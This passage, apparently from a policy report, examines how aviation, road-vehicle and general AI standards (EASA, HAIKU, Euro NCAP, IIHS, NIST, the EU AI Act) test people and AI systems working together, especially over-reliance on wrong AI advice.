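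Under the objectives on explanation, an applicant should define when each explanation will appear, based on how urgent the situation is. If the AI is about to lower the landing gear, which affects how the aircraft flies, the crew should know beforehand. In an emergency, an explanation may have to wait, because reading it would take attention the pilot needs elsewhere. Training should also cover what to do when the system reports that it has left the conditions it was designed for.

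Almost all of this concerns abilities that the designer must build in. The nine teaming objectives set no numerical standard for crew performance and don't require applicants to measure how often pilots accept a bad proposal. A system could give its crew a timely chance to veto every action, and the crew might never use it. Applicants could choose to test for this by making some of the AI's proposals wrong, as in the test described for the ferry.

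EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

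120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a clause-by-clause summary on a website for drone pilots, is a weaker source but adds detail. It reports that the specification on human-centred design calls for explanations that operators can use, support for shared awareness, dynamic allocation of tasks, and ways to manage errors. It also describes a separate specification on risk, which sorts hazards into five classes, from deaths to no effect, and combines them with likelihoods per hour of operation, where "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours.

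Nobody could show anything like that for the crew, because a test with 20 pilots, like the FDA's user tests, is far too small to measure rare mistakes. This is probably one reason the specifications put numbers on equipment failures but describe the crew's part in words.

EASA has limited the consequences by restricting what the first rules will allow. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, the agency says it will at first cap how critical an AI system may be and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers have to retrain offline and bring in each new version through a documented change. This avoids the hardest updating problem, in which a system changes between one flight and the next, but pilots who have adapted to the old model will still have to adapt to the new one.

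In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says that a software tool whose output is fully and independently verified may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool can be relied on. This exemption is reasonable if the check is automatic or someone repeats the work. It is risky if "verified" means that an engineer reads and signs the output, because the engineer may check less as the tool improves. In the blood-clot study, radiologists had the final say on every scan, but some rarely examined the alerts. EASA warns in the same paper that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

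Pilots object to level 2 on different grounds. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that rules should not appear to give an AI even limited operational authority. In a joint position with the international pilots' federation, IFALPA (2025), it asks for calibrated trust and for training that preserves pilots' core skills. The dispute is partly about wording, since EASA also keeps the pilot accountable. But a level 2 system selects and carries out some actions itself, which the association's principle would not allow.

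### After the consultation

EASA took comments on the proposal until February 2026. The proposal is generic, and a second one, planned for 2026, is supposed to fit it into the rules for each part of aviation. The agency's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from airworthiness and air traffic control to drones and ground handling.

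The second proposal had apparently not appeared by September 2026. At the end of May, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was a routine update for aerodromes. In September, the agency's conference paper still cited only the first AI proposal and did not describe the comments on it. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was working to apply the framework to individual domains.

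On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. In level 3 operations, the person may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

Level 2 is not urgent for most companies. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 or 3A system before 2035. If that forecast holds, the agency has years to collect evidence about crews before it must decide on a real product, but forecasts about AI are often wrong. The group that helped develop the first proposal gives an idea of who will shape the next. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, it included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the training company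 CAE.

### The 165 requirements

Designers who want more detail than EASA offers can use *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a set of 165 requirements published in April 2025 by a researcher at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. The requirements come from HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, and are grouped into eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. They include matters that a regulator would usually leave to the employer, such as staff competence and well-being.

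The author worked in four steps:

1. Decide what kind of AI to cover. The choice fell on machine-learning assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers, sorted by EASA's levels.
2. Review 70 years of human factors research and ask what each major idea implies for AI.
3. Turn the implications into requirements that designers can work with and check against evidence.
4. Apply the requirements to prototypes, to see whether they gave the project teams useful ideas.

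Most of the recommendations came from the second step. Charles Billings, for example, who developed the idea of human-centred automation, wrote in the 1990s that automated systems must be predictable and that pilots and automation must know each other's intent. Both principles are harder to satisfy when nobody can follow the AI's calculations. The paper therefore recommends a display of the aircraft's overall safety that the AI does not filter, so that a crew can judge the situation without relying on the AI's own explanation. Drawing on research into accident reporting, the paper also suggests that reporting systems add categories for errors between people and AI. It acknowledges that the choice of ideas was somewhat subjective and drew on its author's four decades of experience.

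HAIKU applied the requirements to three quite different prototypes. One of them, FOCUS, helps a single pilot who has been startled, for instance by a lightning strike. The startle effect usually lasts about 20 seconds. Sensors measure the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and an AI uses these to judge whether the pilot is startled. If the pilot is not looking where the emergency procedure requires, the system then highlights the right instrument. Airline pilots tried FOCUS in two rounds of simulation, and it helped them regain awareness and control quickly.

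COMBI helps a crew of two find another airport when bad weather closes both the destination and the planned alternative. Crews normally need 12 to 15 minutes to weigh fuel, runway length, ground handling and passengers' onward travel. COMBI offers up to three airports in under a minute, and the pilots can question its choices. The author places it between levels 2A and 2B.

The third, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), orders take-offs and landings for controllers at airports with one runway. If an arriving aircraft is flying faster than expected, ISA may move it ahead of a waiting departure, and it explains why on request. The controller can veto the change, but if the controller does nothing for a short time, ISA puts it into effect.

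A test of ISA should examine that last step closely. The system treats a controller who has checked the new sequence and agrees with it the same as one who is busy on the radio and has not seen it. Testers would need eye tracking or a few planted bad sequences to tell the two cases apart, and the veto time should probably be long enough for a busy controller to check the sequence.

The author concludes from these trials that the requirements suit different levels of AI autonomy and different stages of design, and that design teams accept them. This evidence is encouraging but early, since the same project produced both the requirements and the prototypes. Design teams may find the requirements useful without building a safer system, so testing for safety would mean comparing crews using a design made with the requirements to crews using one made without them.

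Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) continued the work on ISA in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*. Their framework is a seven-step cycle that rates a design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in ten areas, including safety, security, human factors, liability and efficiency. A tolerable rating in one area can be accepted if other areas compensate for it. The designers then either revise the design at the same stage or move it to a more mature stage. The researchers chose a prototype because no AI system with a medium level of automation is in use in aviation yet, and they call their findings qualitative for the same reason.

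### Engineering committees and the American regulator

Two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing the engineering standard for machine learning in aircraft through a joint group, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114. EASA works with the group and relies on it for methods of learning assurance, the agency's term for the steps that give confidence that a trained model will perform as required on data not used to train it. The standard covers how engineers specify, train and verify a model. Like the tests of the AI alone that HFES left out of HAISTE, it will not show whether a crew notices when the model is wrong.

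The EUROCONTROL paper describes the FAA's own roadmap for assuring the safety of AI as more about safety than human factors. But a binding American rule already covers the joint system of crew and equipment. Section 25.1302 of the airworthiness standards for large aircraft, which closely matches EASA's rule of the same number, requires cockpit equipment to help the crew, as far as practicable, manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The FAA's advisory circular on the section explains how a manufacturer can show this, for instance by having pilots use the equipment in a simulator. Regulators can apply the rule to a cockpit assistant today, but it was written for displays and controls that do the same thing every time, and it contains no measure of reliance.

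### How cars and drivers are assessed together

Many cars on the road already have driver assistance. The most common kind keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches and stays responsible. Its main risk is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which drivers attend less to the road as the system gets better at driving.

UN Regulation No. 171, adopted in 2024, sets approval rules for "driver control assistance systems". The car must detect whether the driver is engaged, based on whether their hands are on the wheel and where they are looking. If the driver is not engaged, the car must give increasingly urgent warnings and, if the driver still doesn't respond, bring itself to a stop. Drivers who keep ignoring the warnings lose the system until they restart the car. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety case and tests the car on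 a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer must keep reporting safety problems after sale. EU countries and many others apply UN vehicle rules, but the United States does not and has manufacturers certify their own cars.

Euro NCAP, the European programme best known for crash-test stars, began grading assisted driving in 2020. Its protocol that year gave up to 100 points for each of three things:

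- **Driver engagement** covers whether the marketing oversells the system, whether the car monitors the driver, and whether the driver can steer along with it. In one test the driver swerves around an imaginary pothole to see if the system resists.
- **Vehicle assistance** covers how well the car holds its speed, distance and lane, for example when another car cuts in.
- **Safety backup** covers what happens when the system fails, the driver does not respond or a crash is imminent.

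The total is the lower of the first two scores plus the third:

total = min(driver engagement, vehicle assistance) + safety backup

Euro NCAP required 100 points for the grade "Entry", 120 for "Moderate", 140 for "Good" and 160 for "Very Good". In the first round, the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for vehicle assistance, 36 for driver engagement and 95 for safety backup. Only the lower of the assistance and engagement scores counted towards the total, so the car received 36 + 95 = 131 points, earning a "Moderate". If Euro NCAP had averaged those two scores instead, the car would have had 156.5 points and been graded "Good". The BMW 3 Series, whose scores were more balanced, received 172 points and was graded "Very Good".

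Using the minimum is clever because a carmaker gains nothing by improving the automation beyond the point where the driver is still involved. The formula therefore reflects the trade-off the ferry company faced when a smoother aid gave its officers less reason to check. Few other documents on human-AI teams have anything comparable.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates only the safeguards. To earn its top rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands and quickly escalate its alerts through more than one sense. If the driver still doesn't respond, it must slow the car, notify the manufacturer and stay off for the rest of the drive. The driver must start or confirm lane changes and be able to steer without resistance from the system. The system must not work with the seat belt undone or automatic emergency braking switched off.

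In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings, of 14 systems:

| Rating | Systems |
|---|---|
| Good | None |
| Acceptable | 1 (Lexus Teammate) |
| Marginal | 2 (GMC Super Cruise and one of Nissan's two systems) |
| Poor | 11, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta) and Ford's BlueCruise |

Each requirement was met by at least one of the 14, so the failures were not due to impossible requirements. Carmakers have since updated their software, and the table covers only the first round.

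### What the criteria measure and what they miss

These car tests have clear pass marks because the human part is scripted. A tester deliberately looks away or lets go of the wheel and records what the car does. Any competent tester should get the same result, so the test doesn't need 74 participants per arm. But it shows only how the car responds to an inattentive driver, not how often drivers become inattentive or how well they recover.

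Gaze is also an imperfect measure of awareness. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour before it failed to react to a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object although they were looking at it, and a gaze monitor would have rated them as attentive. They had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it.

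Drivers also learn how to avoid the monitor's warnings. In a study that IIHS published in 2024, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They soon learned to respond just enough to silence the first reminder, and escalated warnings became much rarer after the first week. A drop in escalated warnings could therefore mean that drivers are paying more attention or only that they have learned when to respond, and the radiologists' falling rejections were ambiguous in the same way. IIHS has also found little evidence that this kind of automation prevents crashes, so a good safeguard rating suggests that the system poses less risk but does not prove that it has a benefit.

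Four conditions nevertheless make these tests far more concrete than those in health care. The task is narrow, and keeping a car in its lane means the same thing in Germany and the United States. Drivers hold licences, so testers can assume basic skill. An approving body can refuse the product, or a rating organisation can publish a poor rating. Finally, crash records make weak driver monitoring easier to regulate. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had foreseeably misused Autopilot. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks on drivers.

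Aviation meets the first three conditions more strongly than road vehicles but lacks the fourth. Pilots train on each type of aircraft, whereas a driver's licence doesn't cover assistance systems. Nobody flies with level 2 cockpit AI, so there have been no accidents involving it. The industry would prefer to act before any happen. After airlines introduced electronic "glass" cockpits, there was a spate of accidents linked to automation before designers and trainers caught up. The EUROCONTROL paper raises the question of how anyone can certify a safety-critical system if complacency is likely and the AI can fail. It suggests simulations that last for months, long enough for habits to form.

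Airlines already send their pilots back to the simulator at regular intervals, so they could collect such evidence cheaply by occasionally including wrong advice and recording who follows it. Pilots would have to agree to this, and the European Cockpit Association wants their data used only with their collective consent and never to punish them. Crews that fear losing their licences will also behave differently. The paper describes a related problem, which is that after an accident a court may question a pilot either for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice.

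## Why the principles do not become shared requirements

Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers know which authority they have to satisfy, but a bank, hospital or ferry company that wants to test its staff together with an AI system usually has no such authority and no general standard to follow. Public bodies in the United States and Europe are working on documents that would apply across sectors, but none yet specifies how well people and AI must perform together.

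### American drafts that leave the method open

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a standard for every sector and every type of AI. It covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether a product meets its specification. Validation checks whether it suits its intended use, so the evaluator has to know who will use it and for what. The ferry's navigation aid could pass verification because it detects as many vessels as the contract requires, but fail validation because officers using it stop looking out of the window.

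NIST does not intend to prescribe methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. It would put methods in an appendix it calls "necessarily incomplete". The main text would define terms and help organisations set objectives, turn them into requirements and choose tests that fit their resources.

NIST's outline does cover people. NIST warns that a system may work well in one evaluation and badly where people interact with it differently, and it suggests borrowing methods from psychology and anthropology. It also says testers can either break user satisfaction into narrow metrics that software checks automatically or leave it broad and survey users. The metrics give more repeatable results but may miss part of what matters, while surveys cost more and are less precise. NIST leaves the choice to each organisation.

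The draft is still far from becoming a standard. NIST plans to hand it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. INCITS/AI must then propose it as a new project and SC 42 must accept it, after which NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor. Comments on the outline closed on 12 September 2025. On 30 July 2026 NIST still listed only an outline for testing, although it had published a full draft on documenting models and datasets that month. Documentation is probably easier to agree on, since it mostly means deciding which fields a developer should fill in.

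NIST also convenes outside organisations. In 2023 it announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together more than 280 of them, and on 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups:

- the zero draft on testing
- annotation for AI risks and validity
- gaps in evaluation methods
- the limitations of generative AI in intelligence analysis
- documentation templates
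- chemical and biological security

None of the groups is devoted to human-AI teams. The annotation group comes closest because it supports NIST's ARIA programme, in which human testers try out AI applications. In its report on the ARIA pilot, NIST describes rating the testers' conversations with the applications on whether the output met the user's needs and how the exchange ended. Those ratings don't show whether the user went on to make a good decision.

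Membership rules may also narrow the range of views. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organisations can join, and each must sign a research agreement that limits what it may say publicly about the consortium. An independent human factors specialist could vote in HFES's canvass but could not join the consortium.

The most recent general text is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that the agency released on 7 August 2026. An organisation uses it to build its own assessment out of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" tied to the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages, which the ferry company might work through like this:

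1. **Articulate and organise.** The company writes down what it needs to know, for example whether officers notice when the aid misses a small boat.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides that over-reliance is the concept to measure. The event is a simulated crossing with a wooden boat, and the tools are the simulator's log and an eye tracker.
3. **Apply and measure.** Officers make the crossing, and the company records when each one responds.
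4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** The company asks what the results support. They may say a good deal about daytime rain and nothing about night.

This is a sensible way to plan a test, but what gets tested depends on the objectives stated in the first stage. A company whose only stated objective is punctual crossings could complete all four stages without ever running a test in which the aid is wrong. NIST asked for comments by 6 October 2026, including on kinds of testing that the framework does not adequately address, so anyone who wanted it to cover teams explicitly could have raised that.

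NIST's more specific drafts don't fill the gap. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on tests that run without human participants. The November 2026 draft on uplift, open for comment until 22 February, covers people using AI, but a team can show high uplift and still leave many errors uncaught.

### Europe's law on human oversight

The European Union began with a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which is one of the two reliance errors.

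Awareness is a weak requirement. A provider could warn about over-reliance in the training material, and every overseer could pass a quiz on it, yet overseers might still accept as many wrong answers as before. Article 9 is more demanding in one respect, because providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. But providers choose both, and the article does not require the metrics to include overseers' decisions.

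Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write standards on topics including human oversight. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The duties on most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until the standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

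Even this general law, as adopted, exempts military AI and leaves aircraft and cars to their own legislation, which is why EASA is writing separate rules for aviation. Article 14 applies directly to many medical devices that use AI, but not to cockpit assistants or lane-keeping systems.

### Whether the subject is a team

Experts don't agree on what a team is. In *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) count an AI system as a teammate only if it has at least partial autonomy, which begins at level 5 of a ten-level scale. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion once the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. The airport assistant ISA is at level 6 because it puts a new sequence into effect if the controller does nothing. The ferry aid only recommends a course, so it doesn't qualify, and EASA's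 scale also puts it below teaming. The National Academies committee looked for interdependence rather than autonomy and might have accepted the ferry aid.

The choice matters once a standard sets mandatory requirements. A clause requiring testers of human-AI teams to include wrong AI output would cover ISA but could miss the ferry aid, even though bad advice from that aid could lead a ferry to sink a fishing boat. HFES avoided this problem by giving HAISTE a scope wider than teams. Other drafters could do the same, so this is probably the easiest obstacle to remove. However, the same text would then have to suit both air traffic controllers and pedestrians, which makes a common pass mark harder to find.

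### No common pass mark

HFES's 2025 submission *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America’s AI Leadership* proposed that AI in safety-critical uses should be at least as safe as manual operation, both when the AI is reliable and when it is not. This threshold could in principle apply in every sector without a sector-specific number, because the baseline is the safety of manual operation in the same use.

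For example, suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer, and the screening software marks 900 of the cancers and misses 100. Readers working without the software find 71% of the cancers in each group, or 710 in total. Readers using it find 90% of the marked cancers and, according to the eye-tracking study, 39% of the missed ones.

| | Cancers the software marks (900) | Cancers the software misses (100) | Total found |
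|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 639 | 71 | 710 |
| Readers with the software | 810 | 39 | 849 |

The software helps readers find 139 more cancers, but it fails HFES's test because readers do worse when it is wrong. A screening programme would probably buy it anyway, since health services tend to judge screening by its results across the population. Aviation authorities set limits on each kind of catastrophic failure, and they might well refuse a cockpit assistant that helped pilots overall but made them do worse when it was wrong. No measurement can settle which approach is right, because the dispute is about whether gains for some people can make up for losses to others.

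Even if working groups agreed on a measure, they would not arrive at the same limit for every use. Suppose two AI systems are each wrong in 1% of cases and people accept 10% of the wrong answers. In a screening programme with 100,000 scans a year, people would accept 100 wrong answers a year, while on a ferry line with 2,000 recommendations a year, they would accept two. Those two may still do more harm than the 100, depending on who is on board.

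The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI developers support, argues in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that requirements are fairly easy to specify for a narrow system, such as one that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and much harder for general-purpose AI, whose uses nobody can list in advance. This is true of the software alone but less true of a doctor using it, because users vary even when the AI is narrow. In the mammography experiment, the same wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers far more than very experienced ones.

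### Results that do not travel

A product certificate is useful only if the test result holds for the next buyer. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that widening the test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, brings in more sources of variation at each step. Testing human-AI teams widens the test further by adding people.

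Suppose an AI improves accuracy by five percentage points on average, but its true effect varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of six points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the AI reduces accuracy in about one hospital in five. A large trial could estimate the average very precisely without showing whether the AI would improve or reduce accuracy at a particular hospital. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed differed greatly, so the example is plausible.

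Time has a similar effect. NIST notes in its outline that evaluation results generally hold only for a limited time, and that this is especially true for AI because both the system and its surroundings can change.

Results from the driver-assistance tests carry over best from one country to another, because the tests script the driver's behaviour. A car that warns an inattentive driver in Germany will also do so in Spain. Regulators who want results that apply across countries will tend to prefer tests that leave out most of what people contribute.

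### The cost of testing with people

In the invented comparison of 80% with 85% accuracy, each arm needed about 74 people, or 148 in all. If the developer updates the model every two weeks and the company repeats the test each time, it needs 3,848 sessions a year. Even the smallest design, in which the same 29 people work with and without the AI, takes 754 participants a year. These totals cover only one set of conditions, and three kinds of weather, two crew sizes and three levels of experience make 18 sets. NIST warns of this "combinatorial explosion" in its outline.

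Automation makes the imbalance worse. Software can write test cases, run them and repeat them for each new version, so testing the AI alone gets cheaper, while an hour of a radiologist's time costs as much as before. A company with a fixed budget will therefore tend to do more testing of the AI alone.

But cost is only part of the explanation. Airlines already pay for regular simulator sessions, and the US Air Force has run a series of DASH events. Money is easier to find where an organisation already trains its people, or where one test serves many buyers, as Euro NCAP's does. Hospitals mostly have neither advantage. A common standard would therefore have to include the rule on retesting that is still missing.

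### Developers and deployers

The company that builds an AI model rarely runs the workplace where people use it. According to NIST, the model developer knows the model but is unlikely to know what resellers and end users do with it, and end users know their own needs but lack technical insight. The ferry's problem with wooden boats arose because only the developer knew what was in the training data and only the ferry company knew its routes.

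The texts divide the duties differently. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must make oversight possible, and the organisations that deploy a high-risk system must assign it to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Yurrita and colleagues address their 24 guidelines to the AI agent, the person working with it, whoever designs the team, and the organisation, which should, for example, train its staff and audit its teams periodically. The guidelines do not cover the developer of the underlying model. The researchers based them on 93 empirical papers and a workshop with 15 experts, and ten more experts judged them useful for avoiding problems. That is decent support for the advice, but nobody has yet shown that teams following it perform better.

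This is much less difficult for cars because the manufacturer controls the product while people drive it, so a regulator can place nearly all the duties on one company. A hospital that builds its own agents on a general-purpose model is at the other extreme, because it is both developer and deployer and may know little about the underlying model.

A workable requirement would probably have the developer tell the deployer where its training data are thin, and the deployer tell the developer when users override the system or miss its errors. Neither is technically hard, but deployers may fear legal claims over the errors they report, and developers may treat their data as a trade secret.

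### Slow drafting and fast models

HAISTE had no public draft 21 months after its group formed, and NIST's general standard was still an outline a year after publication. Even government bodies that skip formal ballots need time to agree. The international network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The unofficial military dialogue also took about two years to agree on its 22 practices.

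Developers replace models several times in that period, so a standard that names a benchmark or a typical error rate may be obsolete by the day of the vote. These changes affect the human half of the test much less. Bainbridge's 1983 observations about automation still apply to today's drivers, and the over-reliance rate is calculated the same way whatever model produced the wrong answers. Drafters can therefore write durable clauses about planted errors, baselines and representative users now, and keep examples of particular AI failures in an annex that they update more often.

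Agents are the main exception, because methods for measuring how people rely on them are new. The pace of change is a good reason to leave agents to a later edition, but not to delay the rest.

### What the parties want

TechNet (2025), an American network of technology executives, welcomed NIST's refusal to mandate methods. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, took the same position for the US Chamber of Commerce and argued that voluntary standards allow for rapid change while keeping companies accountable. The two letters have the same date, and TechNet's includes all eight of the Chamber's recommendations. Both organizations ask for examples for individual sectors, monitoring after release and a common scale for the severity of flaws.

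Business groups are open to shared measures. TechNet asks for a library of metrics with mathematical definitions, because calling a system "robust" means little unless someone says how robust. Organisations would choose the metrics that suit their situation. The library would be useful because buyers could compare suppliers that used the same metric. Neither letter proposes tests with people, but over-reliance and under-reliance rates would fit easily into the library.

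The severity scale is less convincing for human-AI teams. TechNet models it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws in software. The severity of an AI adviser's wrong answer is not fixed in the same way, because it depends on whether the person catches the error. A scale would have to rate the person and the AI together, so each deployer would need its own score.

Human factors specialists want more specific requirements. HFES's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* calls the principles of the EU, the Pentagon and the White House sound but not detailed enough to act on. Its 11 recommendations include realistic tests of safety-critical systems with representative users. Operators must show that they can notice the AI's deficiencies and take over in time, even when distracted or less vigilant. Developers should also accept liability for how their systems perform.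 HFES argues that users often can't know when an AI is outside its competence, so it is unfair to blame them for failing to compensate.

The argument about blame is strong, particularly for pilots who have to answer to a court after an accident, but it doesn't justify placing all liability on the developer. A hospital that halves reading time after buying an AI has also contributed to the missed cancers. A smaller flaw is that HFES's recommendation on training calls for new training whenever the software is updated, which would mean 26 courses a year if updates were fortnightly. The explanation beside it refers to updates that affect the AI's behaviour, which is a more sensible requirement.

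HFES's policy includes an acceptance threshold, which its planned standard may lack. The drafters may expect that such a strict requirement would have trouble passing a ballot in which AI developers vote.

Others doubt that one framework should govern evaluation. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, praises NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods but objects that NIST's outline treats TEVV as the only way of looking at evaluation. It points out that benchmarks, which compare models, and safety evaluations, which stress-test them, serve different purposes. Marks, a risk consultant, makes a related argument from experience with security assessments, where organisations became good at proving that they had completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk. NIST itself cites Goodhart's Law in the TEVV-Athlon draft,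 which holds that a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure.

If regulators set a limit on over-reliance, a developer could train users to reject more advice of every kind, and the rate would fall while the team got worse. Reporting under-reliance as well would expose this tactic. Complete freedom also causes problems, because without a shared definition of speed, outsiders could not interpret the conflicting figures from the DASH events.

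### A common process with separate thresholds

A compromise would be to standardise how people test and let each sector decide what is good enough. Engineers have done this before with IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, adapting its approach into separate standards for the hazards of cars and of the process industries.

Much of the common part already exists in pieces. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* groups its advice under four long-established kinds of validity and a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability. The four ask whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the test measured what it was meant to measure, and whether the result holds elsewhere. A naval test and a hospital trial can both answer those questions. Combined with planted errors and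 a threshold fixed in advance, the process might look like this in two sectors:

| Shared step | Ferry company | Breast-screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the users | Ordinary watch officers, alone on the bridge | Radiologists with different levels of experience |
| Include AI errors | Boats that the aid does not detect | Cancers that the software misses, and false alarms |
| Choose a baseline | Officers with radar but no aid | The usual reading by two radiologists |
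| Fix a threshold in advance | 18 of 20 officers act at least a mile away | No fewer cancers found and no more needless recalls |
| Name who set it | The company, with its insurer and regulator | The health authority |
| Say what triggers a retest | A new model, display or route | A new model, scanner or group of readers |

Such a standard could use "shall" for the steps without setting the numbers. An auditor could check whether a company planted errors and when it set its threshold. Results would be easier to compare, and a supplier could no longer offer a test of the software alone as evidence about the human-AI pair. Trade bodies would keep flexibility over thresholds, and HFES would get compulsory tests with users. Pluralists could add any other methods they liked.

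The process would not stop a company from setting a low pass mark. The ferry company could follow every step, require only ten of 20 officers to act in time, and still claim conformity. Publishing that number would help only if people in the market read test reports, because an insurer or a rival could then point out that it is lower than everyone else's. The process also would not remove the cost of trials or make results from one hospital apply to the next, though the report would make these problems visible.

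Banking has an early example of sector-specific guidance. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the US regulator of national banks told its examiners in November 2026 to scale controls to the consequences of an AI system's failure, however complex the technology is. In the framework's illustration, tier 4 covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, while tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or their money. The framework creates no enforceable standards, although examiners may refer to it.

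Ranking by consequences is a good start, and other sectors could copy it. Treating human control as a sign of lower risk is more doubtful, for the same reason as in CHAI's patient-safety rating. A loan officer who approves every recommendation is formally in control but catches none of the system's errors. The tier should depend on evidence that people catch these errors, which a common test process could supply.

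The compromise works worst for uses that belong to no sector. A hospital's rules do not cover someone at home who asks a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain, and the developer may be unable to know that the answer will decide whether that person calls an ambulance. HFES wants HAISTE to include uses outside work. Testers could measure how often people in this position follow wrong advice, but it is unclear who would have the authority to set an acceptable rate.
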